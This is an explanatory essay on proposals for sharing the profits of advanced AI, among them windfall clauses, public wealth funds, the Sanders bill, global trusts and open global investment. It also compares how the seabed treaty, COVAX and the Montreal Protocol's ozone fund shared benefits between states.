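Directors must act in their company's interests, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars could look illegal. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, usually defer to directors' business decisions but require donations to be reasonable in size. As a guide, they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this point, the court approved a museum donation that the parties valued at 7% to 17% of the company's net income. A firm at the bottom of the table would owe a larger share of its income than that.

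O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should consider what the promise was expected to cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him over $5.3 billion. That sum would have been absurd pay from a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth.

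In their example, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching profits by 2060 that would oblige it to pay $488 billion every year from then on. They discount for the delay, multiply by 1%, and get an expected cost of about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. Dividing by 1.1, the more usual way to apply a 10% rate, gives about $1.1 billion, which doesn't change their conclusion.

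The argument is strongest for firms that will probably fail. If the chance of success were 20%, the expected cost would be 20 times as high, and a shorter delay would raise it further. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore wanted firms to sign early. Today the law may be less of an obstacle for OpenAI and Anthropic than for an ordinary company, because directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to put the public first. Investors who have paid for a large chance of enormous profits may be a bigger obstacle than the law.

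### Why competing firms might join

A firm might sign a commitment to share its profits to attract idealistic staff, or to make governments less likely to seize those profits. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Union Minière, a mining company that made a fortune from Congolese uranium while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

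*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives firms another reason to join, since sharing the prize could make the race for it less dangerous. It starts from an earlier model in which each firm has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability of avoiding a disaster.

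Each firm gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures how much the firm minds losing. When all firms know each other's capabilities, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

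Now suppose the winner must give a fraction *t* of the prize to good causes, and firms value a donated prize at 1 − *d*. The payoffs become

winner: *s*(1 − *td*)

loser: *s*[(1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*)]

If no disaster happens, the gap between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − *t*)*e*, so firms have less reason to skip safety work. If *d* is 0.3, a pledge of 68% is enough to make the leader in the example completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.8, even though it gives away two thirds of the prize, because without the pledge a disaster would probably have destroyed all of it.

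Firms could also sign a clause before anyone knows who is ahead. With two firms, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and an *e* of 0.5, the model has a 23% risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 per firm. Pledging the entire prize removes the risk, so both firms gain if they value a donated prize at more than 0.58. Firms have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, the risk is 45%, and they need to value a donated prize at only about 0.33.

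These pledges are much larger than the illustrative brackets require. Under those brackets, a firm whose profit is 2% of world output would give away about 10% of that profit, and in the two-firm example a 10% pledge reduces the risk only from 23% to 21%. The model therefore supports a far stricter clause than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, and firms would probably find it harder to persuade investors to accept such a clause.

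In Bova and colleagues' proposal, the clause also takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm is bound while its rivals are free. This protects the firms that join, but a single company can stop the scheme by refusing, perhaps because its government wants it to win. A leader far enough ahead to take every safety precaution and still win gains nothing by joining. Firms in the model rarely want to leave during the race, but the winner may refuse to pay afterwards.

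### How firms could avoid paying

O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group, wherever it earns them, so a firm couldn't escape the clause by moving profits to a subsidiary that never signed it. Selling the AI system to an outside company wouldn't help either, because the sale price would count as profit. A clause written this way would be harder to escape than many taxes. Tax havens capture a significant share of windfall profits from oil and mining during commodity booms, according to the Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026).

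It is harder to stop a firm from reporting less profit in the first place. If it spends its surplus each year on training the next model, it can grow more powerful without ever having a windfall. Basing the payment on the company's market value would solve this, but then the firm might owe money it doesn't have.

The brackets also raise less money when several firms split the profits. Suppose ten AI firms each make profits of 0.9% of world output. Together they make $10.8 trillion and owe $96 billion, or $12 per person. A single firm with the same profit would owe about $1.9 trillion, or $241 per person. A translator who loses her job to AI loses the same income whether one firm or ten make the profits. A clause could fix this by basing the rates on the signatories' combined profits, but then each firm's payment would depend on its rivals' profits.

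Investors may also prefer a company that hasn't signed. O’Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the windfall in shares and giving new investors a prior claim to profits, so that a signatory could still raise money. They accept that if no design avoids bad incentives, a clause may not be worth having.

If the firm pays, someone must still decide who gets the money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether countries should receive equal amounts or amounts in proportion to population, and whether poor countries should come first. They suggest elections for some of the people in charge, or a right for individuals to sue them, which Anthropic and OpenAI have not given to the people they promise to benefit. They would also give firms some influence over spending, because firms might not sign otherwise. None of these measures gives people control of the AI itself. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that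 a firm powerful enough to owe a windfall might be able to defeat any lawsuit. One remedy they propose is to give the people distributing the money access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

### Sharing before the profits arrive

A windfall clause pays very little until a firm is extraordinarily rich, by which time many people may have lost their jobs and the firm may be able to resist sharing. In a 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argued for acting earlier. They would spread ownership of productive assets and the ability to use AI while the technology is still developing, rather than redistribute wealth after AI has concentrated it.

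A public fund could buy shares in AI companies more cheaply by buying early. A 5% share would cost $500 million when a company is worth $10 billion, and $75 billion when it is worth $1.5 trillion. But most young companies never become that valuable, so the fund would need to buy shares in many and accept losses on most. Early ownership is also safer politically, since taking away shares that millions of families already hold is harder than declining to start a new payment.

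The ability to use AI is a less durable benefit. If AI remains a tool, a nurse in Malawi who can use it well may earn more for the rest of her career. If AI can do all her work, her skill in using it will no longer earn her a living, though it may still help her in other ways. Growiec and colleagues conclude that under full automation only policies that spread capital, or the income from it, can reduce inequality for long. They favour giving people capital directly or paying everyone an income funded by taxes on capital. Neither policy would help much in a country whose people own little of the world's AI.

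### National wealth funds

A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to a defined population. Alaska has run one since 1976 with money from oil. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund now holds $91 billion and has paid residents a dividend since 1982. The dividend was more than $3,200 in 2022 but is $1,200 in 2026. The fund also helps pay for the state budget, so even a well-established dividend competes with other government spending.

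OpenAI proposed a similar fund for AI in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) dates to 6 April 2026. The document describes its ideas as early and exploratory, and as a way of "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone". According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give a stake to "every citizen", including people with no investments. But the proposal is for the United States, so the stakes would go to the citizens of one country rather than to everyone.

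Senator Bernie Sanders does the same with a stronger argument. He writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity". This is close to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from the global tree of knowledge. In June 2026 he introduced a bill that would make the largest American AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50%, in shares, into a public fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend could pay more than $1,000 to "everyone in America".

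Dividing that dividend among everyone in the world would give each person about $44, which is at least two weeks' income for someone who lives on less than $3 a day. By Sanders's argument, part of the money belongs to a Nigerian novelist whose books helped to train a model, yet she would get nothing. He could reply that only Congress can tax these companies and that it answers to Americans, which explains why an American fund might pay Americans first but not why it should pay her nothing. The tax would also take half of foreign investors' shares in these companies, including those held by pension funds, whose members would receive none of the dividend.

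Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, reports that the tax would apply to businesses with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company that also does other things would have 90 days to separate its AI business. Any company that didn't hand over the shares would still owe them, plus a $1 million penalty.

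Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate them from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally while owning part of them. He also points out that the funds in Norway and Alaska began with resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that human knowledge is a public resource too, but if so, it belongs to many more people than Americans.

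Some analysts who spoke to The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. Companies can't easily avoid a one-time tax on shares that already exist, and the bill has rules against them moving their legal home overseas. But PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* reports that new companies would also owe the tax when their sales reached the threshold. Founders would therefore have a strong reason to start AI companies in other countries.

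Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. But the idea of a public stake has support in both parties. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump also wants Americans to have a stake in AI companies, but prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. Anthropic, as Sanders quotes it, has called for "national sovereign wealth funds", and the plural at least allows other countries to have their own, though most would have to buy shares that the United States could acquire through a tax.

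### Ownership open to the world

O'Keefe and colleagues outlined three ways to distribute a windfall and called one of them the Windfall Trust. A nonprofit founded later under the same name promotes the broader idea of an international institution that would collect part of AI's gains and provide income or assets to people everywhere. Unlike Anthropic's fund, the institution would not belong to a company that pays into it.

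A global trust would have difficulty getting enough assets. Paying everyone in the world $100 a year would cost $800 billion. To cover that, a trust that spent 4% of its assets each year would need $20 trillion, nearly three times what Sanders expects from half of America's largest AI companies. No government can make companies all over the world contribute, so a global trust depends on donations, windfall clauses or an agreement between states.

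Bostrom's 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by a government, with improved corporate governance and with shares on sale to investors around the world. He argues that this is more practical than a secret national project or an international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, especially if AGI arrives soon. It is also more inclusive than a project owned by one state, because a Kenyan teacher's pension fund, for example, could own part of it.

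Opening ownership of AI companies to the whole world would remove discrimination by nationality but not by wealth, because people with no pension or savings would still own nothing. If AI shares rise tenfold, someone who invested $100,000 gains $900,000, while someone who invested $10 gains $90. A government could buy shares for all its people, but for a country of 20 million, a stake proportional to its share of the world's population would cost $3.75 billion in a single company worth $1.5 trillion. A trust that bought shares for people without savings would correct some of the inequality, but it would need assets that global trusts lack.

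### Who controls the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), a short essay from Epoch AI, ranks schemes for sharing AI profits by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income. Philanthropy gives them none. Under a universal basic income, people can vote for the politicians who send the payments. With a wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder and can collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each person their own shares.

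As an extreme example of the principle, Trammell and Ho imagine giving people switches that can shut down equipment they own. Workers can now withdraw their labour if a government ignores them. If their labour lost its value, the switches would let them withdraw their machines instead. Trammell and Ho suggest that people who are especially worried about politics without paid work might look into the idea. But they don't think cash payments are bound to fail without such protection, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour employers don't want.

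Giving people capital instead of cash they could use to buy it also has a drawback, since some people would rather spend the money. Trammell and Ho think giving capital may still be justified if people would otherwise save too little, if widespread ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners, or if a large fund can invest more cheaply than individuals.

The table runs roughly from schemes that give people less control to schemes that give them more. A windfall clause belongs near philanthropy, although a company that signed one could not withdraw as freely as an ordinary donor. Open global investment gives real control to anyone who buys shares, but it does not include everyone. Huang and Manning's approach comes last because it covers several kinds of policy.

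| Scheme | Who is included | What they receive | Who decides | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | potentially everyone | donations or payments after extreme profits | distributors, perhaps with the firm | distributors, and individuals if the contract allows |
| Windfall Trust | people everywhere | income or assets | trustees | depends on the trust's rules |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | citizens of the United States | a stake in growth from AI | the US government | nobody until Congress passes a law |
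| Sanders bill | people in America | over $1,000 a year at first, later also public services | seven commissioners and Congress | the US government, if the bill passes |
| Open global investment | anyone who can buy shares | dividends and gains in share prices | shareholders, directors and the host government | shareholders, in the host country's courts |
| Early ownership and capability | whoever a programme covers | assets, tools and skills | mainly governments | owners, for the assets they hold |

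Control over capital makes a share of AI's profits more secure only for people who have a share, and foreigners' shares are less secure than citizens'. Suppose a farmer in Malawi owns ten shares in an American AI company. Under Trammell and Ho's ordering, she has more control than someone who receives a monthly payment. But Congress could tax half her shares away, or the president could freeze them in a dispute with her government, and she couldn't vote against the politicians responsible, as an American shareholder could.

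## Sharing between states: treaties, vaccines and AI

A farmer in Malawi can't vote against an American politician who freezes her shares, but her government can negotiate with the US government. Governments have promised to share things with the whole world before. Three of those promises, about minerals on the ocean floor, Covid vaccines and the ozone layer, had very different results.

### Minerals on the ocean floor

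In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that no country should own the deep seabed and that its minerals should benefit everyone, especially poor countries. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea and called the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind". Under the convention, an International Seabed Authority in Jamaica would license mining and share the proceeds fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

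A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would keep one half for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Because the applicant didn't know which half it would get, it had no reason to make one half worse. The Authority could also require companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms, and rich states would have provided most of the money for the Enterprise's first mine.

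The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out. A 1994 agreement brought most of them in by ending the compulsory technology sales, the limits on production and the duty to pay for the Enterprise's mine. It kept the two-site rule and gave the largest economies more control over the Authority's finances. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never ratified it.

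By the end of 2025, no company had mined the international seabed commercially, because metals were usually cheaper to mine on land and states disagreed about the environmental damage. There were therefore no royalties to share, and the sharing rule had not really been tested. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, without the Authority. Bostrom and colleagues hope that states will agree to share AI before they know who will win. The seabed treaty was an early agreement of this kind, but the United States, which had never fully joined it, was ready to go ahead alone once mining looked profitable.

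### Covid vaccines

COVAX, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine organisations set up in 2020, promised every country fair access to Covid vaccines. At first, each country was to receive doses in proportion to its population until it could vaccinate 20% of its people. A country of 50 million would get 20 million doses, enough to give 10 million people two each. This rule was simple and hard to manipulate, but it ignored the severity of each country's outbreak, so it could send vaccines to a country with few cases while people were dying in another. Once countries had reached 20%, those at greater risk would come first.

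The supply of vaccines mattered more than the rule. Rich governments had ordered doses from manufacturers before COVAX had much money. COVAX also relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports in early 2021 when its own infections rose. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of that year but delivered less than half of that. By then, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

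COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, and its organisers estimate that these doses saved 2.7 million lives in poorer countries. But this help came late. According to TARDE's *OMS alerta para urgência de tratado global sobre pandemias*, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that many countries had waited while others secured more doses than they needed, and that this inequality cost lives and prolonged the pandemic.

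The WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 meant to prevent a repeat. Under its unfinished annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reports that participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available during a pandemic to the WHO, which would distribute it by risk and need instead of population. At least half of that 20% would be free and the rest affordable, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article critical of the treaty.

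If manufacturers made a billion doses, the WHO would get 200 million, at least 100 million of them free. Nearly half of the world's people live in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. If those countries could get no other doses, they would receive less than half of an equal per-person share. The 20% applies only to companies that sign contracts, and member states have not settled which companies count as participants.

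Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. After two more weeks of talks in November, they still had no final text, and they now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement can't take effect without the annex. In *WHO* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan reports that delegates in September were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases could take part. Gazeta News attributes the deadlock to conflicting interests among developing countries, richer European countries and the United States. The United States has considered itself outside the WHO since January 2026, so even a finished annex may not bind one of the main vaccine producers.

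### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. China and India had used few CFCs per person but expected to make many more refrigerators. They wanted richer countries, which had caused most of the damage, to help pay for the alternatives.

In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund that would cover the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory in Pune needed $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, the fund could pay for that but not for the factory's other costs. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol, which both had done by 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. They hold half of the 14 seats on the fund's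 committee, and a vote needs a majority of both the rich and the poor countries to pass.

The fund has approved more than $4 billion of projects since 1991. Every country has joined the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. The donors paid partly because they needed the recipients' help to protect their own citizens from ultraviolet light. They also had a list of chemicals to replace, substitutes that worked and costs they could estimate. Countries that refused to join faced restrictions on trade in the chemicals.

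The fund paid for replacing chemicals, so China received the most and countries with hardly any factories received little. This did not divide the money impartially among people. But the main benefit was the ozone layer, which protects people in rich and poor countries alike, and no government can keep it from them.

### Sharing resources, access or profits

According to GovAI's 2025 report, governments may have several motives for sharing AI. They may want poor countries to grow faster, or to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. Leading AI states may also want allies, customers or support for safety rules. The motive affects what a government offers. A government that mainly wants Kenya to prosper might send money, but one that wants its own country's technology used there will probably offer Kenya credit to buy it.

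| What is shared | Main cost | Security risk | Who is likely to be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as chips, data and training | scarce chips and skilled staff | recipients could build dangerous systems | countries without engineers or reliable electricity |
| Access to finished AI systems | computing for every use, and lost sales | users could misuse the systems | people without internet, and countries that providers exclude |
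| Profits | tax revenue or shareholders' returns | low, though a government could buy weapons | people whose government keeps the money |

Resources are the most expensive to share at the frontier. GovAI cites an estimate from Stanford University's AI Index that OpenAI used $78 million of computing to train GPT-4, and a forecast that a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. One resource may be useless without the others. A university with donated chips still needs engineers to use them. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022, so a programme to train more people could mainly supply staff to companies in California.

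GovAI suggests that governments could share computing power through a common pool, as European countries do with equipment for particle physics at CERN, or pay for remote access to data centres. Remote access is safer because the data centre's owner can check what people are doing and stop them, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the owner.

Access to finished systems has the same drawback. A hospital in Zambia that uses a model on an American company's servers could lose access in a dispute between the two governments. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model, nobody can take it away, but terrorists could also download the model and keep it. So the kind of access that gives a country the most independence is also the hardest to make safe.

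Price is another obstacle. A year of ChatGPT at $20 a month costs at least a fifth of an average person's annual income in low-income countries. GovAI reported in January 2025 that no leading developer charged less in poorer countries, though OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India later that year. Even if a system were free, many people in rural areas couldn't get online to use it. One study that GovAI cites found that 47% of city dwellers in sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, compared with 12% of people in rural areas.

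Sharing profits carries the lowest security risk and lets recipients buy what they need most. Governments could tax AI companies and increase foreign aid, or an international fund could buy AI shares and pass on the dividends. If AI companies grew richer by putting people out of work, the fund would grow too, so it would partly insure people against job losses. But it is hard to get anyone to pay. Rich countries have a longstanding UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. Money also gives recipients no influence over how companies build AI.

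GovAI would start with internet infrastructure and narrow applications in areas such as health and farming, since these bring clear benefits and little danger. It also warns that some sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly. That objection is strongest for cheap chatbots in places that already have electricity and internet access.

### Benefits in return for safety

Strategic benefit sharing means offering another country benefits in return for something, such as a promise not to build dangerous AI. All countries may be safer if everyone follows the same safety rules, but each may hope to gain by ignoring them. A benefit available only to countries that join an agreement makes joining more attractive, as the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund did for China and India.

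Nuclear technology is a closer precedent. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear energy. GovAI points out that the treaty improved security but also created a lasting and increasingly contentious inequality between countries with and without the weapons. An AI agreement could similarly leave a few countries in control of the most powerful systems.

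Countries also have to believe the offer will be kept. Suppose a country expects to gain $10 billion from a risky AI programme, and a leading AI state offers it $15 billion over ten years to give the programme up. If there is only a 60% chance the leading state will pay, the offer is worth $9 billion, so the country should refuse. If the leading state first puts $5 billion in an account it can't withdraw from, the offer is worth $11 billion, and the country should accept. Such deposits become more important as AI grows more powerful, because a state with an overwhelming advantage would have little to fear from breaking its promise.

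The form of the benefit also affects the risk of a race. GovAI cites models in which sharing AI technology makes a race more likely, because it gives a country that was too far behind to compete a chance of winning. Sharing medicines or money would do less to close the gap, although a government could spend some of the money on chips.

Benefits that depend on a government joining a safety agreement are harder to reconcile with impartiality. If Belarus rejected the agreement, a nurse in Minsk could lose a system that helps her diagnose patients, though she did not choose the government that made the decision. Even in a democracy, people who voted for the agreement would lose the benefit along with those who voted against it.

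A state that sets conditions on sharing a technology can still give equal weight to the interests of people in the recipient country if the conditions prevent a danger that threatens them too. Refusing to send advanced chips to a government that won't let inspectors check how it uses them could meet this standard, provided the state treats its allies the same way. Withholding a tuberculosis test from people to win their government's vote at the UN would not, because the test is harmless and the vote has nothing to do with their safety. GovAI gives another suspicious case, in which a powerful state restricts a technology that would have spread through trade, then offers to relax the restriction in return for concessions, so the recipients would only be getting back something the state had taken from them.

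An impartial scheme could put conditions on access to dangerous technology but share safe benefits, such as flood warnings and medicines, with everyone. A hostile government could still keep these benefits from some of its people, but the scheme itself would not exclude people to put pressure on their rulers.

### Where governments stand

The UN's proposal is the most inclusive. In 2024 its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund, as IISD reports, and UN members asked for ways to pay for AI skills and infrastructure through voluntary contributions. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes the aim of the resulting 2025 report as a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country. This is a sufficientarian goal, but it sets a minimum for each country instead of each person. If a $3 billion fund gave $20 million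 to each of 150 countries, Tuvalu would get about $2,000 per person and India about 1.4 cents.

Guterres set the $3 billion target in February 2026. He argued that without investment many countries would be "logged out" of the AI age, and that investment would also benefit the companies building AI (UN Geneva, 2026). In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (WAM, *Guterres*, 2026). On 23 November he still described the fund as a proposal, though a UN-supported network for building AI skills had grown to 27 centres (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

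American policy has been to sell AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, with help from government loans and guarantees. The stated aims were to spread American technology and standards and make other countries less dependent on America's adversaries. That September, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

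The United States restricts chip exports mainly to keep advanced computing from the militaries of China and other rivals, but it has relaxed some limits. In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a Biden administration rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its older advanced chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. He said this would support American jobs and taxpayers. The administration did not justify either policy as a way of sharing with the rest of the world, though buyers abroad may gain from both.

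China presents its policy as help for countries that others have excluded. According to GovAI, China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative made "shared benefits" one of three basic principles and promised help with infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. A year later, Guterres welcomed the organisation's establishment, according to Trend's *UN chief calls for inclusive global governance of artificial intelligence in Shanghai*. China also has an interest in finding customers for its own AI and weakening support for American chip controls. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare this kind of rivalry to competition over foreign aid, but with fewer alternative suppliers.

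Other governments have concentrated on safety. In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a call for common safety standards and possibly a new international institution. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists leaders or officials from Kenya, Singapore and South Africa among those who endorsed it, but none from the United States or China. Its supporters ask governments to give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted testing. That would help a country check whether an AI system is safe, but would not give its people a share of the profits.

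The financial commitments are small. GovAI lists $100 million from an American-led partnership in 2024, and another $100 million for AI in Africa from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners in 2023. The African programme comes to about 7 cents per person on the continent. The US Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023, and most borrowers must repay such funding. By comparison, the ozone fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

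### What the precedents predict for AI

Donors paid most reliably for the ozone layer because they needed something from the recipients. Poor countries had votes in the seabed negotiations but no mining companies, and during the pandemic they had little to offer vaccine manufacturers. The pandemic annex is partly an attempt to change this by linking the samples that companies need to vaccines for poor countries.

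Some countries have similar leverage over AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could demand better terms because it is a huge market, OpenAI's second largest in 2025. Countries with important minerals or cheap electricity can bargain too, but Chad has much less to offer than India. If states share AI only through bargains, people in the weakest countries will probably get the least. Negotiating as a group would help these countries, as it did when developing countries won half the seats on the ozone fund's committee.

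COVAX is the best example of how private companies can limit a sharing agreement. Its fair rule for allocating vaccines was little use because manufacturers had already sold most of the early supply to other buyers. Similarly, a government that promises to share AI can deliver only what it can tax, buy or order a company to provide. An AI agreement would need contracts with the companies before a shortage begins, perhaps reserving part of their computing capacity for health ministries in poor countries.

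Sending a vaccine dose to Ghana leaves one fewer for Germany, whereas the owner of an AI model can share a copy and keep the original. Sharing last year's model could therefore cost its owner little apart from lost sales. Running the model still takes chips and electricity, so countries that receive a copy could lack the computing power to use it. A mistaken decision to share a model also can't be reversed once people have downloaded it, whereas a country can stop supplying a vaccine.

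Military uses make AI harder to share than any of the three precedents. No country loses a military advantage when a refrigerator factory in India stops using CFCs, but a model that finds weaknesses in hospital software can also find them in an enemy's software. Governments may share medical applications and refuse to share the general systems behind them, much as nuclear states share power reactors but not weapons. The ozone fund also had a task that could be finished, whereas the cost of keeping up with AI may rise every year.

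*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new institutions, cautions that plans based on organisations from decades ago often underestimate how much world politics has changed. The United States, for example, increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. The precedents make modest funds for internet access, training and safety testing plausible, especially where donors expect to gain from them. They offer much less support for a worldwide income from AI profits. Over 35 years, even the ozone fund, the most successful of the three, has approved projects worth only a little over 50 cents for each person now alive.
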